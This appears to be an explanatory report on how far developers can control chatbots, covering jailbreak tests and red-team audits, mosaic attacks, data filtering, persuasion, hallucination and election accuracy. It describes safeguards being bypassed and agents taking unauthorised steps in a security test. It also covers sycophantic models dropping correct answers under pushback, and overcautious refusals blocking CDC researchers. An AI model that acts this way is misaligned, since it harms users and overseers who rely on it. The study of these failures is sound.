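The same product could also respond differently to the same kind of attack. The researchers ran each combination of product, language and target up to three times. The attack succeeded at least once and failed at least once in half of the combinations for Gemini and 35% of those for ChatGPT. The attacking model worded its messages differently each time, so some of this variation came from the attacker. But a developer that wanted to permit a certain kind of answer would presumably want its chatbot to give it every time. Google may have chosen to make Gemini permissive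 overall without being able to set how permissive it is on each subject.

### Investigators with twelve hours

In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, GAO investigators tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without telling the developers. They chose these chatbots because they were among the most widely used, and randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators worked by hand and kept going after refusals. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*.

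Safeguards activated on all four chatbots. The chatbots refused requests, and companies removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these measures with common bypass techniques and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They then checked it through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, although the information in them was not new and some of it was wrong.

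MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests covered one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between products. GAO assigned products to scenarios at random, which kept the investigators from picking an easy product for each scenario but also meant that no product was tested on both. GAO did not name the product behind each result.

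Four trials are still enough to conclude that the products, as they stood that spring, were probably not reliable against a patient team, though GAO could not quantify how unreliable they were. If a team like GAO's had only a 50% chance of succeeding with each product, it would have succeeded with all four about 6% of the time. It would almost never have done so against products that reliably held out for 12 hours.

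It is unclear whether these failures show that developers cannot control their chatbots. No company's safeguards held, including those of Anthropic, whose chatbot did well in the other two tests. But the investigators used known techniques, which the companies could have prepared for. The companies had also concentrated their strongest protection on a few dangers, such as biological weapons, which GAO's scenarios did not involve. If the companies had given explosives and attacks on the grid the same protection, GAO might have needed days or weeks to get past the safeguards, but the companies would probably also have blocked more questions from mining engineers and electricians.

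The companies' replies to GAO help to separate what they could not prevent from what they permitted:

- OpenAI went back over 325 of ChatGPT's responses. It identified three that fell short of its policies, and said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts behind them. It also complained that GAO had not clearly separated ChatGPT's contributions from outside research and the investigators' own knowledge.
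- Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with other sources, so it had not measured uplift. The company said it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated".
- Google said that GAO had tested earlier models and that newer ones had improved. It also pointed to its policy against dangerous uses, which it expects users to follow.
- SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said it moderates different accounts differently, and that the paid US accounts GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones. It said it had since improved every layer of its technology.

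OpenAI's count suggests that the company and GAO disagreed about where the limits were. GAO assembled its plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and its own experience. Many parts of an attack plan are innocuous when someone asks for them separately. If OpenAI is right that only three responses broke its rules, those rules allowed the rest, including any that GAO found useful. The failure would then lie partly in the rules, because a model that followed them perfectly would still have helped with the plans.

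OpenAI's second test, with Astra, is less informative than it sounds because the company replayed requests that investigators had written for a different model. When ChatGPT refused a request in the spring, the investigators tried something else, and they would have done the same with Astra. The replay shows that OpenAI blocked some known workarounds, but not how long a new team would need to find others. IBTimes UK notes that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the result when GAO published its report.

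SpaceXAI's reply comes closest to an admission that a company allowed some of this behaviour. The company said that it applies different moderation to different customers and considers people with paid American accounts less risky, though it did not say that it meant Grok to help with attacks. A terrorist can also pay for an account, so the company may have been following a policy that served its ordinary customers well but worked badly against someone like GAO's investigators.

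Anthropic's statement fits inability better than unwillingness, since a company that expects any single protection to fail is not claiming that it could have stopped a determined team. Its complaint about uplift also has some merit. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. But the complaint is about how much harm the answers could do, and the chatbots still gave answers that their safeguards had at first withheld.

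The companies' reviews of suspicious accounts did not stop the tests either. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two companies removed parts of chat histories, but the investigators already had the information, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Walsh recalled one company pointing out that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third a safer alternative. That may fairly describe the average exchange, but an attacker needs only an occasional harmful answer.

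### Every model fails, but at very different rates

Researchers at the technology company Cisco found both patterns when they tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Their attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all gave information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

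An attacker would usually succeed on the first attempt against the weakest of these models. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average against the strongest and would have a better than even chance of succeeding within nine, so even that model only delays someone who can keep trying.

Jailbreak success rates ranged from 8% to 88%, which is too wide a range for the limits of the technology to fully explain. Some developers were clearly doing much better than others. But part of the range could reflect the age and size of the models, and the restrictions that keep a rate low may also block legitimate users. The Next Web also reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. A company that accepts a higher success rate to avoid such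 cases is making a choice, but it isn't necessarily being careless.

### How far the differences point to choice

In these tests, the wide differences between products on simple requests suggest that developers are making different choices, while the failure of every product under persistent attack suggests that developers cannot prevent it. The tests differ in their methods, dates and models, which could undermine this inference. CCDH's percentages are not directly comparable with Cisco's, for example, because CCDH asked plain questions and Cisco tried to get round refusals. But the differences within each test are also large. In the CCDH study, all ten chatbots received the same kinds of questions over the same two months, and in the Canadian audit the same model attacked every product. Differences between the studies cannot explain why Claude and Perplexity, or Claude and Gemini, behaved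 so differently within the same study.

The dates of the tests matter more, because companies change their products. Meta AI helped in 97% of its answers to CCDH's plain questions in late 2025. About six months later, the Canadian auditors' more determined attacks succeeded against it only 5% of the time. The two tests covered different requests, so comparing them doesn't measure improvement, but Meta had told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and the auditors saw its classifier at work. Meta may have had a suitable classifier in 2025 and not used it, or it may have built one before the second test. Either way, Meta AI ranked near the bottom of one test and, within half a year, near the top of another, which would be surprising if no one could have prevented the original failures.

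The Canadian auditors tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model. Its low failure rate suggests that a company does not need its largest model to resist this kind of attack. Larger models from the other companies might have done better than the free versions in the audit, but if so, those companies chose to give the public the weaker ones.

Claude's results also show the limit of what a developer can choose. GAO's investigators tested the Claude 4 generation, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), and Haiku 4.5 belongs to the same generation. Claude resisted nearly all the automated attacks in Canada but gave GAO what it wanted in under 12 hours. The automated attacker had at most 20 messages and could not go back and retry after a refusal, while GAO's investigators could take as long as they needed. Steel and colleagues cite research in which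 a more adaptive automated attack succeeded 96% of the time against a model considered nearly immune to single-message attacks.

The two apps in the Canadian audit give a rough idea of how much choice is involved. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time in Gemini's app and 7% in Claude's. Google could probably have avoided most of that 60-point difference if it had accepted whatever drawbacks Claude's caution has for legitimate users, which the audit did not measure. The remaining 7% may be harder to prevent, and no company in these tests has shown that it can stop people who are willing to spend a day on the attack.

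When a company cannot prevent a failure, it still decides whether and how to release the model. By 2024, OpenAI's internal tests had shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, according to The Next Web. The next year, employees predicted that its models might soon give meaningful help to people with little training in biology. OpenAI later rated GPT-5 "High" for biological and chemical risk, added safeguards and released it. The company may not have known how to make those safeguards work against everyone, but it knew about the weakness and could have limited who received the model or what the model could do.

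## How control differs when a system gives information instead of acting

Developers can limit a model by letting it only answer questions. The output of such an information-providing system takes effect only through a person who reads it. An acting system changes things itself, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling a machine that answers questions an oracle and one that carries out commands a genie. He was writing about hypothetical machines far more capable than people, but the distinction also fits current products. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, GAO's Kevin Walsh gives the example of a chatbot, which can plan a holiday, and an AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools and could one day book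 the holiday.

Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong update for a company's mail server. The update has no effect unless the network administrator installs it, and she may notice the mistake first. An agent with her password could install it without her, and the company might lose its email before anyone had reviewed the decision. Agents can also take steps that nobody authorised, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

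### Limits on actions and limits on answers

A system that acts needs the means to act, and people can withhold them. The administrator could give the agent a copy of the mail server to work on, require her approval before it restarts anything, and keep a backup so she can undo a bad change. These measures don't depend on the model behaving well. If a firm gives an agent a payment card with a £100 limit, the agent can't spend more than that, even if someone has jailbroken it.

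Such limits have weaknesses. An administrator who receives 200 requests for approval a day will probably stop reading them. Nobody can reliably take back an email after an agent has sent it, or make a secret private again after an agent has published it. Customers also have a reason to grant an agent more access than it needs, because an agent with little access can do little work. Still, the people in charge can list what the agent can do and decide whether to allow each action.

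| Means of control | Acting system | Information-providing system |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Withhold a tool, a password or money | Withhold a subject, including from people with a good reason to ask |
| Approval | A person checks each important step | A person could check each answer, but not what the reader later does with it |
| Observation | Logs can show what the system did | Logs show what the system wrote |
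| Reversal | Possible for some actions | Impossible once someone has read the answer |

An answer has no equivalent of the £100 limit. The reader can use it years later, apply it to any number of targets or pass it on, and the developer usually won't find out.

Dual use is also harder to manage in answers than in actions. Before an agent probes a server, its developer can at least require proof that the customer owns that server. A written explanation of a flaw applies to every server that has it, so the developer has no one server to check and must rely on what it knows about the user.

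### Information that is already available

The harm an answer does depends on its uplift, meaning how much it helps the reader beyond what they could find elsewhere. Refusing to answer therefore prevents little harm if the reader could easily have found the same information in a library.

Uplift can consist of saved time. According to GAO, the chatbots turned existing information into viable attack plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving that much time could be dangerous even if every fact was public, because a person planning an attack in a rage would have less time to reconsider and the police would have less time to notice the preparations. But GAO made no controlled comparison, so the weeks or months are an estimate.

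*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did make such a comparison. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

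The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped and only weak evidence that it didn't, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

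Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

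The effect was smaller than the models' scores on written biology tests, where they outperform experts, would suggest. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognise such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show hand movements that are hard to explain in writing. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Some of the safety of a system that provides information therefore comes from the limits of its readers, which would not constrain a system that operated laboratory equipment itself.

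The trial is dated. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and developers have released several generations of models since. People have also had more practice with chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, helped fund the study, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and say the funders had no authority over the design.

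According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The trial could not rule this out either, because its interval includes more than a doubling of success. A developer that waits for clear proof of such help may need a much larger trial, and will probably have replaced the model by then.

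### Harmless answers that add up

Even if a developer knows exactly which information is dangerous, a user may be able to assemble it from harmless parts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this a mosaic attack. For example, a malicious program may consist of functions that each have an ordinary use. Someone who knows how they fit together could request them in separate conversations, and a filter that checked each answer separately would allow them all.

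Suppose an office chatbot helps employees with bookings but must not reveal the date of a colleague's surprise party in 2027. A filter blocks every answer that gives the date. The colleague initially considers all 365 dates equally likely and asks only permitted questions, about the budget, the caterer, the director's holidays and the room.

| What the colleague learns | Dates still possible | Total leakage (bits) |
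|---|---|---|
| The office has set aside money for a party in June | 30 | 0.12 |
| The caterer works only on Fridays | 4 | 1.63 |
| The director, who never misses a party, is away until 15 June | 2 | 3.76 |
| The party room is closed on 18 June | 1 | 8.51 |

The colleague now knows that the party is on 25 June, although none of the answers gave the date. The last column uses a measure from Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. If the colleague's belief in the correct answer was *p*₀ before any questions and is *p*₁ now, the leakage is

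p₁ × log₂(p₁/p₀).

The logarithm measures the belief's proportional growth. Multiplying it by *p*₁ gives more weight to beliefs that end up strong. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but only the first leaves someone fairly sure of the secret. The first scores 2.85 bits and the second 0.03.

The answer about the closed room settled the question for the colleague. For someone who knew nothing else about the party, it would have ruled out one date of 365 and revealed about 0.00001 bits of information. The harm in an answer therefore depends on what the reader already knows, which a filter can't detect from the answer alone. Checking the whole conversation would help, but the colleague could start a new conversation or call the caterer.

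Glukhov and colleagues also worked out what it would take to guarantee a limit on leakage, like the limit the £100 card puts on spending. If the answers are independent of one another in the right way, *k* answers leak at most *k* times the limit for one. To keep the total below 1 bit over 100 questions, the chatbot could leak an average of only 0.01 bits per answer. One method is to choose at random whether to answer each question or return a blank, with the chance of answering set by the most an answer could leak. The colleague with two dates left learns a full bit from the answer about the room. If no answer could leak more than that, the chatbot would have to leave 99% of the questions unanswered, including those from an employee who only wanted to book the room.

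A better method might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method with such a guarantee limits what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the forbidden subject. People who ask about something unrelated need not lose anything. The researchers compare the problem to data privacy, where removing names from records often fails to protect people because age, address and other details together can still identify them.

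In an experiment with multiple-choice questions related to biological and chemical weapons, individually innocent questions extracted about twice as much information about biology as a standard automated jailbreak did. The innocent questions also set off a safety filter less than a third as often. For chemistry, the advantage was clear with only one of the two attacking models. The attackers were small models, and answering multiple-choice questions is far easier than building a weapon.

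The 2023 paper acknowledges that a user who gets a chatbot to print every letter of the alphabet has, in a sense, all the parts of any secret document, but learns nothing without knowing how to arrange them. Mosaic attacks are most useful to people who already know which parts they need, and the novices in the laboratory trial often didn't. But a capable chatbot may help with that too, if it will explain the overall structure.

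### Keeping the model ignorant

A chatbot can't reveal information that it lacks and can't work out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of pre-training text by training several models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The researchers first searched the training text for terms from a list related to biological threats. They kept every document with fewer than two such terms, which was over 90% of the total. In the strictest version of the filter, they discarded the rest. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on some of the remaining documents and put back those it labeled safe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

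The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on subjects outside biology. On questions about biological threats, they scored no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately, and somewhat better when they could compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing material. The models still resisted relearning the subject, whereas several hundred training steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards of other kinds. Training on harmless text, which weakened one of the best post-training defences, had no effect on them.

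The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the subject, on the theory that an attacker would then have to correct it. This worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the models' knowledge of the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a user supplies the missing text. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models a summary that contained the answer. The filtered models then did well. Another defence, called circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a forbidden subject. Models trained this way could not easily use the summaries. But when the researchers combined the summaries with further training, every defence failed.

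A search tool creates the same problem, because the model can look up what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model would add little help in that case, since a person could use the search tool directly. That is true if the danger lies in a single document that is easy to find and understand. But GAO's investigators got help turning public information into a plan, and a model that was never trained on a subject might still do that well if it can quickly process the documents it finds.

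The weakness could also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that hosts its own model could keep the removed documents in a separate database and give only trusted users access to it. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers, while other users of the same model would get answers limited by how little it learned about the subject in training.

### When an answer is almost an action

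Some outputs take effect with so little help from the reader that the distinction between informing and acting starts to break down.

Computer code is the clearest case of information that resembles an action. A chatbot that writes a program has only produced text, but the reader may be able to run the program without understanding a line of it. That takes much less skill than the laboratory work, for which the novices had to learn to use a pipette.

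It is also hard to judge code by reading it. The 2023 paper by Glukhov and colleagues applies Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a certain property, such as being harmful. Consider a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the user's files if it finds one. The program is dangerous only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have been trying to find out whether one does since 1742. The theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and a filter can still recognise many ordinary harmful programs. But Glukhov and colleagues point out that antivirus companies have the same difficulty in practice, especially when programmers disguise what their code does.

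If a chatbot runs a program itself, it is acting, so its developer can use the controls for actions, such as running the code in a sandbox. When the chatbot only provides the code, the user decides where to run it. Giving a system less power to act can therefore leave the developer with less control over the result.

### Answers that work on the reader

Persuasion also takes effect through a reader, but it does so by changing the reader's judgement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

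The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the subjects, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI models beat them by another 4.6 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

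A filter would have little to block in such a conversation, because arguing for a policy is legal and often useful, and raising money for a children's charity is not normally misuse. The concern is that one political party, or a fraudster, could use a persuasive chatbot to talk to millions of people at once without any single message containing anything false or forbidden.

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool built around the AI. Limiting length and speed is closer to a spending limit than most controls on information are, because nobody has to judge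 what the AI wrote. But short, slow replies would annoy people who want a thorough explanation, and an AI as persuasive as a trained champion debater could still have a large influence if it held millions of conversations.

Conversations that feed delusions present a different problem, because the person harmed is the user, who usually isn't trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the chatbot could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In some, the chatbot emphatically endorsed a user's belief that they were being persecuted or had a special identity. Users tended to rate conversations with more potential for distortion highly, so training on user approval could make the problem worse,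 as it did with flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The information in these conversations is often of no use to anyone else, so uplift doesn't describe the harm. Each reply may also look like ordinary sympathy, while the effect builds over weeks. The researchers measured only the potential for harm, because they could read the conversations but not see what users later believed or did. A developer faces the same limit, though it can interrupt a long conversation, train the chatbot to disagree, or suggest that the user talk to someone they trust.

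In both cases, the reader is a weaker safeguard than in the mail-server update example. The administrator can check a recommended update against the manufacturer's website, but someone whom a chatbot has gradually convinced of a conspiracy may reject the sources that could correct that belief.

### Chatbots that search and use tools

Many chatbots both provide information and act. ChatGPT can answer questions directly, search the web or carry out tasks, depending on the product and settings. Classifying each function therefore makes more sense than classifying the whole chatbot.

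Searching the web changes little in the world, but it can let a chatbot give users information that developers filtered out of its training data. It can also bring in text that someone wrote to mislead the model. That text might lead a chatbot that can only answer questions to give a bad answer, but if the chatbot can also send email, it might send private documents to a stranger.

Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that a tool such as an email program might combine several permitted outputs into something harmful. An attacker who combines them by hand has to know how they fit together, but an agent might work that out and carry out the plan itself. The developer can reduce this risk by separating permissions, for example by never letting an agent both read the web and send email in the same task.

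### Which kind is easier to control

A system that only provides information is easier to control if the main worry is what the system might do by itself. It can't delete files or spend money, however badly its training has gone wrong, and a reader can usually check an answer before using it. That protection is weakest for persuasion and delusion, and for code that the reader runs without understanding.

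If the worry is that a person will misuse a system, one that takes actions is easier to control than one that only gives information. Its developer can cap its spending, require approval for its actions, check their targets and sometimes reverse the results. The developer of a chatbot that only answers questions can do almost none of this once the user has the answer. Glukhov and colleagues' results also suggest that guaranteeing a limit on what users can infer from the answers would make the chatbot nearly useless on the subjects the limit covers.

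But most systems that act also give information. An agent that can repair a flaw in a mail server can usually explain that flaw to its user, so its developer has to control its answers as well as its actions. Taking away a chatbot's tools removes the risks from its actions but not from the information it gives. To reduce the remaining risks, the developer has to intervene before an answer reaches the reader, by limiting the information in the model, the answers it gives or who can use it.

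## Controlling whether the information is true

A developer can use a classifier to block an answer about a pathogen without knowing whether the answer is correct. To make an answer correct, the developer needs a reliable source for whatever the user asks, and the model has to use that source properly. Readers usually can't tell from an answer's wording whether it is true.

Google's model Gemma once invented defamatory stories about US senator Marsha Blackburn. At a Senate hearing, she told a Google executive to shut the model down, and Google disabled consumer access to it the next day, according to Jacob Mchangama, a free-speech advocate who objects to such official pressure. Google could cut off consumer access within a day, but it had no equally quick way to make Gemma truthful about everyone a user might name.

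### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The researchers prove that pre-training would lead to such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes. They compare writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Take a pile of statements, half of them from the true training text and half chosen at random from all the plausible falsehoods. A language model can sort this pile because it gives every statement a probability. Statements above a fixed threshold count as valid, and the rest count as errors. The result is

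error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid answers to a question and |E| is the number of false ones. The last term, δ, compares the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold with the share of the training text that does, and it is small if the model's confidence matches the text. The formula means that the rate at which a model writes falsehoods is at least twice the rate at which it misjudges statements, minus two corrections that are usually small.

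A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. Suppose a model misjudges 15% of the pile and δ is 0.01. Then at least 2 × 0.15 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 28%, of its answers about birthdays will be false.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its output would not resemble the training text, so δ would be large. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would make a poor general assistant.

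Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such patterns. Einstein's birthday appears often in the training text, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. A method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear only once to estimate how many are missing. For example, if a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

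If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes users ask about people roughly as often as the text mentions them. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, the full formula gives a minimum of about 18%.

Some other errors are easier to fix. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, but the company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

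The proof assumes that the training text is true, but real text contains myths and mistakes. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theory behind this work defines truth only by the source a model learns from. By that definition, a model that repeats a wrong date from an encyclopedia it learned from is not hallucinating.

### What tests reward

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a wrong answer scores no worse than admitting ignorance.

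Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of them right and scores 70, but gives 30 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each false answer, the model that guessed would score 40 and the other would still score 60.

Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to specify how confident a model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a model would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is one point at 50% and nine at 90%. Answering would then improve a model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds *t*.

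The four researchers put much of the blame on the field's shared tests, and three of them worked at OpenAI, which sells the models. A developer can penalise confident errors in its own training whatever the public tests reward. But it might then fall in the rankings customers look at, so the incentive the researchers describe is real.

Models also sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. Researchers at University College London, working for UNESCO, found that models answered simple questions about climate science correctly about 90% of the time. When users repeatedly disputed the correct answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. Eight out of ten changes to a wrong answer came after the first mild objection. The flattering GPT-4o similarly endorsed whatever its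 users believed. A test that asks each question only once would miss these changes.

### How often chatbots are wrong

Just before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the evaluation company Forum AI reported that nearly 40% of chatbots' answers about the elections contained a factual error. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency AFP reported this result without saying how many questions Forum AI had asked or how it had scored the answers. In May, Forum AI had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found errors in nearly 36% of the election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

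The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) got a far lower figure. It asked seven chatbots and search tools real voters' questions in October, and 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Counting misleading claims as well raises the share to 10.9%, so part of the gap between the two organisations may come from how each defines an error.

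In the IFPG test, 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. In Forum AI's test, for example, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline.

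In IFPG's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. But Claude refused violent requests more reliably than most of its rivals in the CCDH and Canadian tests. A developer's success at withholding information is therefore poor evidence that its chatbot is accurate. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG ran part of the test through the programming interface. IFPG said it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

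The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and other members on one of the largest studies of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The study involved 22 organisations from 18 countries and covered 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they put 30 common questions to the free versions of four assistants, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports at least one significant fault in 45% of them.

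That figure is often higher than the share of false answers, because it covers several kinds of fault. Sourcing faults, such as claims that the cited page did not support, were the most common, and 31% of answers had significant ones. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and 14% lacked the context a non-expert would need. Journalists also checked whether an answer confused opinion with fact or attributed views to a broadcaster that it had not expressed.

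| Assistant | Any significant fault | Significant sourcing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would add this, and it may have produced extra sourcing faults. The raters worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, so they had some interest in the outcome.

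The assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant fault, down from 51% in a test the BBC published in February 2025.

The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A Polish research body repeated the test in Polish and announced similar results in January 2026 (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, 2026).

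However, users might not get more accurate information elsewhere. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were better than search engines at not spreading them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. But NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time in January, though the test covered only ten claims.

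### Voting advice that favoured two parties

A chatbot can also mislead people without stating anything false. Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online guides that match voters' views to party positions. The authority's *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%.

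The two parties were the far-right PVV, with about 30% of first places, and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Several others, including the Christian Democrats, almost never appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

If a chatbot recommends GroenLinks-PvdA to one left-wing voter, the advice looks reasonable, and a filter that checks this answer would find nothing wrong. The bias becomes visible only when someone submits many voter profiles and counts the recommendations. Suppose voters' views are spread evenly over ten parties. An accurate chatbot would recommend any two given parties to a combined 20% of voters. A chatbot that recommends those two parties to 56% of voters gives at least 36 in every 100 the wrong match.

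The authority said that the bias was not deliberate and resulted from the way chatbots work, according to The Jakarta Post (2025). The voting guide it used for comparison was also imperfect, since the makers of such a guide have to choose which policies to ask about. That choice could shift some matches, but it is unlikely to explain why so many different voters received the same two answers. The direction of bias can also differ between products. In Forum AI's May study, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned right.

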